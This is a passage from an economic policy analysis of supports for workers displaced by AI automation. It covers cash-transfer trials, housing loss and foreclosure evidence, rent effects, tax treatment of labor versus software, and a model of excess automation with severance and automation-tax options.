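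The payments were temporary, and participants knew when they would end. Quitting a career for three years of $1,000 a month would be rash, since the person would then have to look for work with a gap in their job history. Some people may instead have taken time off precisely because the money was temporary, but in Seattle and Denver, husbands whose families had five years of payments reduced their hours more than those with three. OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024) reports that the economist Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute worries a permanent program would speed up a long decline in employment among some groups. He would rather top up wages, which amounts to full wage insurance. If a worker lost a $40,000 job to automation and could find only one paying $25,000, the government would make up the $15,000 difference.

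Nobody in the modern trials paid a tax to fund the money, which limits what the trials can predict. With $1,000 a month and a 20% tax on all income, a person earning $60,000 would break even, so there would be no income effect, but they would keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar. The trials measured how people respond to being richer, so they cannot predict what this person would do. Someone earning $80,000 would be $4,000 a year poorer, which might lead them to work more, but the lower reward for an extra hour would push them to work less. The negative income tax experiments did reduce the reward for work, but they enrolled only poor families.

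Jobs were also easy to find during much of the research. In spring 2022 there were about two vacancies for every unemployed American. A recipient in Texas could turn down a bad offer and expect another soon. The trial's effects were larger there than in Illinois, where employment grew more slowly. If AI left fewer jobs than people who wanted them, a cash payment could not shorten anyone's search. A fall in work among recipients would then cost the economy less than the trials imply, as with longer unemployment benefits in a slump.

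Researchers could fill part of this gap fairly cheaply. A trial that paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people recently dismissed from exposed occupations, chosen by lottery from a larger group, would cost $36 million in payments. That is less than a fifth of the $200 million that Anthropic has committed to research on such policies. A third group could receive the same amount as wage insurance or longer unemployment benefits, to show which form of support gets people back to their old earnings sooner. However, the trial would need at least three years to report, and it would still take place while unemployment was about 4%.

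## Keeping a home after the job has gone

Rent or a mortgage payment is usually a household's largest bill, and it stays the same when the pay stops. Some workers live in housing that their employer provides, so they can lose their job and home in the same week. Most people rent or own independently of their work and lose their home only if they fall far enough behind on payments.

### Housing that comes with the job

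In the 2000s Japanese manufacturers used large numbers of dispatch workers, whom an employment agency hires and sends to a company for a fixed term. Many lived in dormitories that came with the job. When exports collapsed after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, companies cancelled contracts early, and workers who lived in the dormitories had to leave them, as Shinoda's *Which Side Are You On?* (2009) describes. *Dispatched and Displaced* (Assmann and Maslow, 2010) describes a man who had worked at a car factory for three years and learned on December 15 that it was his last day. About 500 people spent the New Year in a tent village that volunteers had set up in a central Tokyo park. The labor ministry eventually let them sleep in its auditorium.

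These workers lost their jobs to a recession, but automation would have put their homes at risk too. According to *非正規労働者の雇止め等の状況について* (2009), from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, employers had ended or planned to end the jobs of about 247,000 non-regular workers between October 2008 and December 2009, 58% of them dispatch workers. Officials could confirm the housing situation of 110,733 of those dismissed by April 2009, and 3,245 of these (2.9%) had lost their homes, according to the Gender Equality Bureau's *住宅・生活支援等*. If the same share applied to all 247,000, about 7,000 people would have lost a home. The true number may be higher, because officials relied on what employers chose to tell them and people without an address are hard to trace.

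In December 2008 the Japanese government opened 13,266 empty public flats to jobseekers who had lost company housing (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *廃止決定していない雇用促進住宅の最大限活用について*, 2008). The average rent was about 25,000 yen (roughly $250) a month. Leases ran for six months and could be extended for another two years, and people without unemployment insurance could apply. The government also paid employers 40,000 to 60,000 yen a month, for up to six months, for each former worker they let stay rent-free (Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, 2009).

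Help of this kind reaches only people who know about it. Biggs and Horie (2009), in *‘Lehman Shock’ Fuels New Wave of Homeless in Osaka*, interviewed a 40-year-old man who was homeless within two months of losing a warehouse job. He did not know that he might qualify for assistance and had not applied. A UBI of $1,000 a month would have covered four times the rent on one of the public flats, and people would not have had to apply each time they lost a job. But even a universal payment can miss people. Japan's one-time payment to all residents in 2009 was sent to registered addresses, which many homeless people no longer had.

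Some employers still provide housing. In August 2026, Osaka City was offering city flats, first come, first served, to people who had lost company housing because they were dismissed (Osaka City, 2026). Applicants must still be in that housing or have left it within the past month. Few American workers get housing from their employers. The main exceptions include live-in building managers and foreign farmworkers on H-2A visas, whose employers must house them.

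### China's Housing Provident Fund

China does not tie its housing benefit to one employer. Under its Housing Provident Fund, which began in Shanghai in 1991 and later spread nationwide, the employer and the worker each pay 5 to 12% of the worker's wage into an account in the worker's name. The whole balance, including the employer's share, belongs to the worker. Workers can use it to buy a home, repay a mortgage or, within limits, pay rent. The fund also lends to home buyers at lower rates than banks do.

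When a job ends, the deposits stop and the local fund office freezes the account. Under national rules from 2018, a worker who starts paying in elsewhere can transfer the balance after six months of steady contributions. Anyone who does not start paying in elsewhere can withdraw it once the account has been frozen for six months. A dismissed worker may therefore go through the most difficult months without access to the full balance, although many cities allow some withdrawals for rent or mortgage payments.

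On a salary of $60,000, four years of deposits would come to $24,000 at the lowest rate and $57,600 at the highest, before interest. That would cover 16 to 38 months of rent at $1,500 a month. Workers who are already repaying a mortgage usually have much less, because they spend the deposits as they arrive. If they are dismissed, they lose both their wage and the deposits that helped to pay the mortgage.

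Like other savings accounts, the fund most benefits people with high wages and long careers. Around 175 million workers contribute, which is well under half of China's urban workforce, and most gig workers do not contribute.

### From a missed payment to losing the home

How quickly an American household loses its home after a missed payment depends mostly on whether it rents or owns. A typical one-bedroom apartment in the United States rented for about $1,500 a month in February 2026, according to Henwood's *Getting $750 a Month Didn't End Homelessness*. That is 30% of monthly pay for the household that lived on one $60,000 salary, and almost three-quarters of the average unemployment benefit that replaces that salary, which leaves $541 for food, utilities and everything else.

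Florida stops paying unemployment benefits after 12 weeks, so a worker dismissed there on June 30 might miss the rent on October 1. The landlord can go to court after giving three working days' notice, and the worker could be evicted before the end of the year. A homeowner who misses a mortgage payment that day has more time. Federal rules generally stop the company that collects the payments from starting a foreclosure until the loan is more than 120 days overdue, around the end of January. Foreclosure then takes months or years. Owners whose home is worth more than they owe can also sell it before the lender takes it.

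The best estimates of how often this happens are for homeowners. In survey data from 1991 to 2010, a layoff made a household about 6.5 percentage points more likely to fall behind on its mortgage than similar households without one, or roughly one extra household in arrears for every 15 that lost a job (Kessler, 2019, *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*). Far fewer households lose their homes.

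Renters are harder to study because many move out before a case reaches court and then drop out of surveys. They also tend to have lower incomes and smaller savings than owners, so a layoff probably threatens their homes more. Japan's figure of 2.9% is a rough guide at best, because it covers people in several kinds of housing and only the first months after dismissal.

### Do unemployment benefits prevent foreclosures?

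*Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer* (Hsu, Matsa and Melzer, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that public support keeps people in their homes. It relies on differences in when, and by how much, American states changed their maximum unemployment benefits. If benefits protect homes, raising a state's maximum should reduce mortgage arrears among people who have lost a job and leave arrears unchanged among people still in work.

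An increase of $3,600 in the maximum total unemployment benefit, about 12 weeks of payments at the time, prevented 13% of the usual rise in mortgage arrears after a layoff. The 2014 version of *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance* (Hsu, Matsa and Melzer) found that the effect was strongest among households with little money in the bank. Benefits also reduced arrears among owners who owed over 20% more than their home was worth and so had a financial reason to walk away.

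The researchers then looked at the federal extensions of unemployment benefits during the Great Recession, which varied widely by state. In 2009 they were worth up to $30,950 in New Jersey and $5,960 in South Dakota. After adjusting for differences in unemployment, the researchers found that an extra $3,600 had about the same effect as before. From this they estimated that the extensions prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures between 2008 and 2013, two-thirds more than the two main federal mortgage-relief programs combined, according to the American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018).

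Keeping people housed was a side effect of these payments, which would be an expensive way to prevent foreclosures if that were their only purpose. The federal extensions cost about $250 billion, or close to $180,000 for each of the estimated 1.4 million foreclosures they prevented, according to the 2014 study. The team calculated that government-backed mortgage companies avoided $46 billion of losses, which offset some of that cost.

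Kessler reran the analysis and found that it had mixed the effect of benefits with that of a strong state economy. In 2003, 32 states had laws linking the maximum weekly benefit to the state's average wage, so benefits rose when a state was doing well. People who lose a job in a prosperous state also find it easier to keep paying the mortgage, for instance because they find work sooner. After Kessler adjusted for this, the estimated effect of ordinary state benefits shrank by nearly 65% and that of the federal extensions by more than 40%, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

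The data are still compatible with a substantial benefit but cannot establish its size. For ordinary benefits, Kessler's range of plausible values includes both the original estimate and no effect. If the 1.3 million figure shrank by the same proportion as the estimate for the extensions, it would be about 750,000.

Better evidence comes from the pandemic, although it concerns debts other than mortgages. *Unemployment Insurance as a Financial Stabilizer* (Flamang and Kancherla, 2022) uses credit records to measure how closely late payments followed local unemployment. While benefits were unusually generous, the link weakened by half for car loans and by two-thirds for credit cards. It strengthened again after states ended the extra payments, which 26 states did earlier than planned. The researchers could not test mortgages because a separate program let many borrowers postpone their payments.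 But if unemployment benefits help a family pay its car loan, they probably help it pay its mortgage too.

### Cash for homeless people in Denver

No trial has followed dismissed workers to see whether a UBI keeps them housed. In the closest research, people who were already homeless or poor received unconditional cash. The Denver Basic Income Project enrolled 807 homeless adults from late 2022 and assigned them at random to three groups. It excluded people with severe untreated mental illness or addiction. Every participant also got a phone with a data plan or a small stipend for their own phone. *Denver Basic Income Project Year One Evaluation Report* (Brisson, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024) compared participants' answers at enrollment and ten months later.

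| Payment over one year | In own house or apartment, at start | After 10 months | Able to pay their bills, at start | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month | 6% | 44% | 29% | 60% |
| $6,500, then $500 a month | 6% | 48% | 29% | 54% |
| $50 a month | 12% | 43% | 30% | 36% |

Several news organizations attributed the large rise in the first two groups to the cash. In Westword's *Learning the Right Lessons From the Denver Basic Income Project*, David Anderson, who has long campaigned for rigorous trials, pointed out that the group on $50 did almost as well and that the differences in housing were not statistically significant. Many people leave homelessness within a year without any cash program, and temporary housing vouchers were available in Denver at the time.

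Brisson and colleagues suggest that even $50 a month may help, or that the phones and contact with staff helped. The trial can't show whether they did, because every group received something. But $600 over a year would not cover one month's rent in most American cities, so it's hard to see how it could have housed 31% of the group that received it. Most of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

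The trial could also have missed a moderate effect, because only 345 people answered the housing question both times and the margin of error when comparing two groups is about 12 percentage points either way. Among people who had been sleeping outside or in vehicles at the start, 43% of those on $1,000 a month had their own home after ten months, against 28% of those on $50. But these subgroups had about 25 people each, so the gap is roughly three people. The larger payments did help with bills, which matters more for keeping a home than for finding one.

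Henwood's trial in California paid 103 homeless people $750 a month for a year. USC, which ran it, announced that recipients were 20% more likely to leave homelessness, but Henwood's later article is more cautious. It argues that the payments would have to be closer to a full month's rent or last longer, and that vouchers tied to rent may house people sooner.

### Rise Up Alameda

The pilot in Alameda, across the bay from San Francisco, is closer to a displaced worker's situation because most participants had a home to lose. It paid 150 low-income residents $1,000 a month for two years from December 2023. The city chose them by lottery from 2,368 applicants and compared them with 180 people who got no payments. Household income averaged about $32,000 when they applied.

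The City of Alameda's final report, *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026), found no clear effect on housing situation, evictions or mortgage default. Recipients were more financially secure, however. After two years, 35% had more than $500 saved, compared with 12% of the comparison group, and 16% were going into debt, compared with 27%. The report suggests that the savings were too small to let people buy a home or move out of a shared one.

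The result on evictions is weak evidence in either direction. If 5% of the comparison group had faced eviction and the payments had halved that rate, the difference in groups of this size would have been only about four people, too few to distinguish from chance. Savings of $500 might stop one late payment from becoming an eviction, but they would not cover the rent for a worker who was out of a job for six months.

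Families in a similar pilot in Austin, Texas, spent more than half of their $1,000 a month on housing, according to Community Impact's *Austin families given $1,000 a month spent most of it on housing* (2024). This shows what people needed the money for, but not how many would have lost their homes without it.

### $1,000 a month against the rent

Many of the best-paid AI-exposed jobs are in cities with high rents. Alameda's median rent was $2,394 in 2023. San Francisco's was similar, San Jose's was higher, and Seattle's was around $2,000. The table compares a month of support with rent in Alameda and with rent for a typical one-bedroom apartment nationwide.

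| Support per month | Amount | Share of $1,500 rent | Share of $2,394 rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI, one adult | $1,000 | 67% | 42% |
| UBI, couple | $2,000 | 133% | 84% |
| Unemployment insurance, national average | $2,041 | 136% | 85% |
| Unemployment insurance, California maximum in 2025 | $1,950 | 130% | 81% |
| Unemployment insurance, Alabama maximum | $1,192 | 79% | 50% |

A single programmer who lost a job in Alameda would need both unemployment benefits and the UBI to cover the rent, which would take 81% of the combined $2,950 a month. Once the unemployment benefits ended after 26 weeks, the UBI alone would fall almost $1,400 a month short of the rent. Clerical jobs are spread much more widely across the country, and a dismissed clerk who shares a $1,500 apartment with a partner could stay there on two UBI payments, although with only $500 a month left for everything else.

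A couple who had received $2,000 a month for years might also have rented a larger apartment because of it, so the money would already be going to rent when one of them lost a job. Unemployment insurance is paid only after a job loss, but it can affect borrowing beforehand. Hsu and colleagues found that lenders offered lower mortgage rates and higher credit-card limits in states with more generous unemployment benefits, presumably because they expected fewer borrowers to default.

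### Would landlords take the money?

A common objection to a UBI is that landlords would raise rents by the amount of the payment. The argument is strongest where the number of homes cannot grow. If every tenant in a city has more to spend and nobody can build, tenants bid against each other for the same apartments and rents rise.

Even then, landlords would be unlikely to get all of it, because people also want to spend more on food, cars and other things. How much they would get depends on three responses: how much more housing people want as their incomes rise (a), how much less they want as rents rise (b), and how much more housing owners supply as rents rise (s). Each measures the percentage change that follows a 1% change. For a rise in income of g percent, rents rise by approximately:

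ag / (b + s)

In the earlier example of ten adults with a UBI and a 20% levy, the six with the lowest incomes gained $46,000 on a combined income of $130,000, so g is 35. Suppose a and b are both 0.5, which is within the range economists commonly estimate. If supply is fixed (s = 0), rents rise by 35%. A tenant who paid $1,000 a month would pay about $350 more, which is just over half of the average gain of roughly $640 a month. If s is 1, rents rise by 12%, or about $120 for the same tenant, and the landlord gets less than a fifth of the average gain.

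This probably overstates the effect, since it assumes that poorer tenants rent in a separate housing market. The levy would leave the three highest-income adults with less to spend, and some of the homes they no longer wanted would become available to others. Rents would rise most for the cheapest apartments and might fall for expensive ones.

Supporters also reply that recipients can move, because a UBI pays the same everywhere and doesn't require them to live near a job. Someone with no job in San Francisco has less reason to pay its rents, and could take the $1,000 to a town where it covers most of the rent. Landlords also have less power to raise the rent if tenants can leave. Asking rents in San Francisco fell by roughly a quarter in 2020, when many office staff could work remotely and moved away.

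For a displaced worker, however, moving means paying a deposit, leaving friends and perhaps a partner's job, and often going somewhere with fewer job openings. The people most able to move are those who no longer expect to find work. Moving also shifts some of the extra demand for housing to cheaper towns, where local tenants would face higher rents unless builders could easily get land and permits for more homes.

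Trials as small as Alameda's cannot show whether a universal basic income would raise rents. The nearest evidence, from housing subsidies, is mixed. Gabrielle Fack estimated in 2006 that each extra euro of housing benefit in France raised the rents of low-income tenants by 78 cents. Stephen Gibbons and Alan Manning found that when Britain cut its housing benefit in the 1990s, landlords bore about 60 to 66% of the cut through lower rents. But when Michael Eriksen and Amanda Ross studied a large increase in American rent vouchers, they found no overall rise in rents, though rents rose most in cities where housing supply responded least to demand.

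French and British tenants could spend those benefits only on housing, so a landlord who raised the rent was often charging the state as much as the tenant. Under a UBI, tenants would keep every dollar they saved on rent, and so would have a reason to bargain or look elsewhere. Landlords should therefore capture a smaller share than they did in France. But a national UBI would reach all tenants at once, including those in San Francisco and other cities that build little housing. In those cities, a large part of the payment could well go to property owners, and $1,000 a month would protect a dismissed worker who stayed less than the table suggests.

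## How each kind of support changes the incentive to automate

Employers decide whether to replace a worker partly by comparing costs, and the support they provide is one of those costs. The earner on $60,000 with an average family health plan costs the employer almost $88,000 a year:

| Cost to the employer | Per year |
|---|---|
| Pay | $60,000 |
| Employer's share of the health premium | $20,832 |
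| Payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare | $4,590 |
| Retirement contribution of 4% | $2,400 |
| Total | $87,822 |

A program that did the same work for $75,000 would cost more than the worker's pay but less than the total cost of employing the worker. If the state paid for health insurance out of a tax unrelated to employment, the worker would cost the employer $66,990, and the employer would have no financial reason to buy the program.

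That comparison holds only while pay stays at $60,000. Most labor economists think workers bear nearly all the cost of their health insurance through lower pay. If they are right, competition for staff would eventually turn most of the employer's saving into higher pay, and the program would again be the cheaper option. Taking benefits off the payroll would then slow automation mainly for a few years, or in jobs near the minimum wage, where employers cannot cut pay to cover the cost of benefits.

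### Estlund's case for moving costs off payrolls

Cynthia Estlund, a law professor at New York University, makes the fullest argument for doing this. In *What Should We Do After Work?* (2018), she accepts that workers may bear much of the cost, but finds the evidence mixed and points out that the beliefs of those who make hiring decisions also matter. The investment banker Steven Berkenfeld told a Labor Department conference that some chief executives would explore every alternative before hiring another full-time employee. He said they first ask whether they can automate the work, then whether they can outsource it or give it to a contractor.

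Estlund proposes deciding what workers should be entitled to and then, separately, who should pay. Some duties have to stay with the employer. Only the employer can make a machine safe or stop a manager from discriminating, and having to pay for injuries gives it a reason to prevent them. But an employer does not cause a worker's cancer and cannot prevent it, so charging the employer for treatment only raises the cost of employing people. Estlund would fund health insurance from broader taxes, such as a steeper income tax.

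Family leave needs both an employer duty and shared funding. The employer must hold the job open because no one else can. If it also had to pay the absent worker, it would have a reason to avoid hiring women of childbearing age. States with paid leave mostly spread the cost through a payroll tax, which removes that reason but makes everyone slightly more expensive to employ. Estlund applies the same reasoning to low pay and would rather top up wages with public money than rely on a very large increase in the minimum wage.

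When companies replace employees with contractors to avoid paying for benefits, the usual response is to make them responsible for the contractors too. Companies can still avoid the cost of benefits by automating the work. Public funding removes this reason to use contractors or automate, and it also covers freelance translators, who have no employer.

Estlund expects only a modest effect on automation. The effect would be largest where a firm automates mainly to save on labor and smaller where the machine does better or safer work, so it would mostly affect the layoffs that are hardest to justify. Many people will object that employers ought to pay what their workers need, and that public top-ups subsidize bad employers. Estlund shares this intuition but thinks acting on it backfires once employers can easily do without workers. She would keep the present system until a replacement was in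 place.

### How the tax system treats workers and machines

Taxes widen the gap between the cost of a worker and the cost of a machine. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the effective tax rate on labor, after deductions, was 25.5 to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. About half of the decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

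The 2025 tax law moved further in the same direction. The table gives the estimates for corporations from the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), which measures the share of an investment's return paid in tax over the investment's life.

| Investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
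| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |

The rates are so low because a firm can now permanently deduct the full cost in the first year. A corporation that buys a $100,000 machine saves $21,000 in tax at once, so the government in effect pays 21% of the price and later collects 21% of the return. If the investment only breaks even, the government's share of the price and its share of the return cancel out.

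The effect on layoffs is probably small. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the law made business capital 2.3% cheaper to use and would raise investment by about 1.4%. A firm that rents an AI model by subscription gains nothing directly, because it could already deduct the fee in the year it paid, as it does with wages. The owners of the data centers get the tax break, and their customers benefit only if prices fall.

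Employer spending on training that is useful only within the firm has the same 1.8% effective tax rate as software, so the tax code does not favor software over that kind of training. The Mercatus Center wants to lift limits that date back to a 1933 framework, but these apply mainly to other training. Workers generally cannot deduct the cost of training for a new occupation, the kind displaced workers are most likely to need.

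Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the gap between tax rates on labor and capital leads firms to automate work even when the benefit is slight. Suppose a job costs $60,000 a year with a person and $57,000 with a machine. The firm saves $3,000 a year by switching. If the worker then stays out of work, the government loses at least $15,300 a year in tax on the job, which the firm has no reason to consider.

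In one model of the US tax system, the best policy is to tax labor less and capital more, at rates of about 18% and 27%. These rates would raise employment by 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by a similar proportion, though the welfare gain would equal only 0.38% of consumption. If Congress would not change the current rates, a 10.15% tax on using machines for work that people do comparatively well would raise employment by 1.14%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut costs by more than 10.15%, so they would not buy a $57,000 machine that saved less than that.

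### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give a different reason why firms might automate too much: each firm loses only part of the sales its own layoffs destroy. The main example in their paper, *The AI Layoff Trap*, has seven identical firms. The calculation below sets the wage at $60,000 and scales the other amounts to match.

The first quantity is the saving from automating a job:

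s = w − c

Here w is the wage and c is the cost of the AI that replaces the worker. The example sets c at 0.3 of the wage, or $18,000, so s is 0.7 of the wage, or $42,000.

The second is the spending that the firms lose as a group when one worker is dismissed:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The worker gets back a share η of the lost $60,000 wage from a new job or from benefits. With η set at 0.3, the worker is $42,000 worse off. Workers spend a share λ of their income on these seven firms' products. With λ set at 0.5, the firms together lose $21,000 in sales, or 0.35 of the wage. Each firm, including the one that dismissed the worker, loses a seventh of that, $3,000.

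Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it, because the firm automates the easiest jobs first. The number k measures how fast the difficulty rises. With k equal to 1, automating the first job costs almost nothing extra, and automating the job at the 65% mark costs an extra 65% of the wage, or $39,000.

Each firm automates until the next job is no longer worth it. It counts the full saving but only its own share of the lost sales, so with N firms the share of jobs it automates is:

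(s − ℓ/N) / k = 0.7 − 0.05 = 65%

If the seven firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales:

(s − ℓ) / k = 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%

Automation raises profits by an average of $3,675 per original job at 35%, but by only $975 at 65%. Workers' total income, including income from new jobs and benefits, falls by about a quarter at 35% and almost half at 65%. Both the firms' owners and their workers would be better off with less automation.

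A promise among the seven firms to automate only 35% of their jobs would not hold, because each firm would earn more by breaking it whatever the others did. If one firm went to 65%, it would gain $2,700 for each job it had started with, while the other six would lose $5,400 between them. If four of the seven kept to the agreement that was best for the four of them, they would still automate 50% of their jobs.

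### What each kind of support does in the model

A UBI paid from general revenue leaves the 65% unchanged. It raises every firm's sales, but by the same amount whether or not the firm dismisses anyone. The worker gets the payment before and after the layoff, so a dismissal still costs the firms $21,000 in sales.

Publicly funded support that depends on losing the job, such as unemployment or wage insurance, makes automation less harmful without slowing it. If the support raises η from 0.3 to 0.65, each dismissal costs the firms $10,500 in sales instead of $21,000, so they automate slightly more than before, 67.5% of jobs. The level that is best for them jointly rises much more, to 52.5%, which halves the gap between the two levels.

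Severance pay slows automation because the firm that dismisses the worker has to pay it. A payment of 20% of the wage, or $12,000, cuts the firm's saving from automating a job to $30,000. Workers spend half of the payment on the firms' products, which offsets some of the lost sales. Firms then automate about 46% of jobs.

| Change to the example | Firms automate | Best for joint profit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
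| None | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| UBI from general revenue | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Public support raises η to 0.65 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 points |
| Firm pays severance of 0.2 | 46% | 25% | 21 points |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% | 29 points |
| Automation tax of 0.3 | 35% | 35% | None |

Severance lowers the level of automation that is best for a company's owners because the payment is a cost to them. Profit-sharing, which resembles OpenAI's "efficiency dividends", has little effect on that level even when it is generous.

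The model overstates how much severance discourages automation because it covers a single period, while in practice a firm pays severance once and saves the wage every year. Block's terms would give the $60,000 worker $27,700, about 9% of the wage per year if the AI does the job for five years. At that rate, firms in the model would automate about 56% of jobs. A firm also pays no severance when it automates by not hiring, which accounts for most of the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations.

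Some of the older employer guarantees would have discouraged automation much more. A Jobs Bank that paid 85% of a worker's wage would cost $51,000 in the example, more than the $42,000 saving, so a firm would automate a job only if it had other work for the worker. The carmakers expected to have other work, and installed robots. On the docks, though, the employers' contribution was a fixed yearly sum from 1960 and a capped one from the early 1970s, so removing one more worker cost them little or nothing extra. That was much of the deal's appeal.

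Sweden's job-security councils likewise protect workers without discouraging layoffs, because employers fund them through a flat charge on payroll. American unemployment insurance discourages layoffs somewhat. States charge employers a higher payroll tax when more of their former workers claim benefits, but they cap the rate, so a firm already at the cap pays nothing extra for another layoff.

The tax that funds a UBI can also change the result. With a 20% levy on all income, a worker who loses $42,000 also stops paying $8,400 in levy, so spending falls by less. Firms would automate 66% of jobs, and the best level would be 42%. This UBI narrows the gap between the two, but only through the levy. A wage tax could have the opposite effect. A tax of about 17% of wages would cover a UBI's gross cost, and if employers bore a quarter of it, firms would automate about 69% of jobs. If the payments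 also raised wages, as Korinek and Juelfs expect, each 1% increase in wages would add about one percentage point to the share of jobs that firms automate.

### A tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. They set it equal to the sales that a firm's automation costs its rivals:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the example, that is six-sevenths of $21,000, or $18,000 a job. The tax doubles the cost of the AI, so each firm chooses to stop at 35%. A tax on profits would not have this effect, because it takes the same share of whatever the firm earns and leaves its most profitable choice unchanged.

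If the government kept the tax revenue, the firms would be worse off than with no tax and no agreement. If it returned the revenue to them in equal shares, they would earn as much as if they had cooperated, but the dismissed workers would get nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend it on wage insurance, severance supplements or retraining. As workers recovered more of their lost income, each layoff would do less damage and the tax could fall. But the tax would not cover much support. The right tax is $9,000 a job when η is 0.65, while raising η from 0.3 to that level costs $21,000 for each dismissed worker.

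Governments would not need to get the rate exactly right, because the loss grows with the square of the gap. In the original example, a tax half as large ($9,000) would bring automation down to 50% and remove three-quarters of the loss.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of their assumptions. If wages fell by 20% as automation spread, firms would automate 46% of jobs when the best level would be 22%, so most of the gap would remain. The gap would disappear only if wages fell almost to the cost of the AI, and by then people still in work would be nearly as badly off as those who had lost their jobs. If owners spent half of their profits on the firms' products, instead of nothing, firms would still automate 61% of jobs.

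Letting new firms enter the market does not help, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A UBI could make the problem slightly worse by raising sales and attracting more firms. More productive AI also makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from the others, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

They do not relax the assumptions of identical firms, a single sector and a single period. They argue that adding more sectors would make the problem larger, since a worker dismissed by a bank also spends less in shops. But the size of the gap depends heavily on λ, and a value of 0.5 is hard to defend for most industries, since a dismissed insurance clerk, for example, did not spend half their income on insurance. If λ were 0.05, firms would automate 69.5% of jobs and the best level would be 66.5%, a gap of only three percentage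 points.

If the "sector" is the whole economy, λ is much higher, but then some of the money that firms save on wages goes to AI suppliers, who pay staff and buy chips, and some goes to owners, who spend or invest it. Buyers also benefit from lower prices, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they understate this gain because they measure income in money. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger even though total labor income hardly changes.

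The model would be more convincing if profits were falling across an industry while all its firms laid people off, since technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would look for this in customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. They say that displacement has not yet reached the scale their argument needs, and that they have identified a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. Their model is a good guide to which kinds of support affect a firm's decision, but its percentages are only illustrations.

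### Would a brake stop useful investment and hiring?

Opponents of automation taxes say that machines raise productivity and therefore wages. The ITIF (2020), a think tank that promotes technology, argued that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation criticizes Acemoglu and colleagues for treating self-checkout machines as a loss to workers without counting the other work cashiers could do instead. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) rejects the premise that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labor.

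There is good evidence that tax breaks for equipment increase investment. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) finds the effect strongest in small firms and those short of cash. The breaks also seem to have created jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite a study of earlier tax breaks that compared counties where local industries benefited more with counties where they benefited less. Investment was 3.3% higher and employment 2% higher in the counties that benefited more, with no difference in wages.

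This finding counts against the view that cheap machines mainly destroy jobs, though some of the jobs may have moved from other counties, and the equipment was not AI. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that workers benefit when firms buy better machines for work that machines already do, but not when firms automate a new task for a tiny saving. They would therefore combine an automation tax with a slightly lower tax on capital.

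This requires tax officials to tell the two apart. If a firm gives its ten accountants an AI model and a year later has seven, it may have automated three jobs, lost some clients or stopped doing work that nobody needed. Estlund notes that a robot is hard to define. A start-up that never employed an accountant has no jobs to count, and taxing only the established firm would move the work to the start-up. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think officials could make the distinction accurately enough with payroll and purchasing records, which they can compel firms to hand over.

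*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens instead, rates a levy on automation as hard to audit and a token tax as easy. But a token tax costs the same whether the AI replaces an accountant or helps one, so it would be a poorly targeted way to discourage layoffs. South Korea took a simpler route by changing its tax credit for automation investment, which people called the first "robot tax". According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one evaluation suggested that this change could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. Governments that already subsidize automation can do something similar without having to count automated tasks. Any national tax could push work abroad unless it covered imported services, as some carbon policies cover imported goods.

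Mandatory severance is easier to administer but can discourage hiring. If a firm expects to dismiss one in four of the people it hires, and owes each of them $27,700, every new hire costs it an extra $6,900 on average. Firms that are unsure whether AI will soon do a job have the most reason to hesitate to hire for it, and the people they would have hired are often young. Employers may also use contractors to avoid paying severance.

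Public insurance, or health cover funded outside the payroll, doesn't penalize hiring in this way. Lower taxes on labor would also encourage firms to keep people without making machines more expensive, but the government would have to raise the money elsewhere. Estlund wants some brake on automation to give workers more time. If the same jobs disappear over twenty years instead of five, more of the people in them will retire or retrain first.

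An automation tax could start later and be temporary. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) calculate in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* that taxing AI becomes worthwhile only when office workers start to consider moving into manual jobs, because before then the lost output outweighs the benefit. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay for office work and other work changes enough for some office workers to reach that point by 2030, but in the modest scenario pay barely changes.

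## Political support and opposition

Most measures to support displaced workers or slow their displacement require a law, which needs a majority to pass. Employer-provided benefits have organized defenders because the people who already have them would notice the loss. A UBI has gained well-known advocates among AI executives and government ministers, but the people it would help most, such as graduates no firm hires, don't belong to any organization that can demand it.

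### Who defends job-tied benefits

Unions won much of this support, and some protect it even against public programs that would do the same thing. In February 2020 the Culinary Workers Union, which represents hotel and casino staff in Las Vegas, warned its members that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for government health insurance would end the union's own plan. Finland's largest union federation opposed the country's trial of unconditional payments, arguing that a national version would cost too much and discourage work. The federation also had an interest in the outcome because Finnish unions have close ties to the funds that pay earnings-related unemployment benefits.

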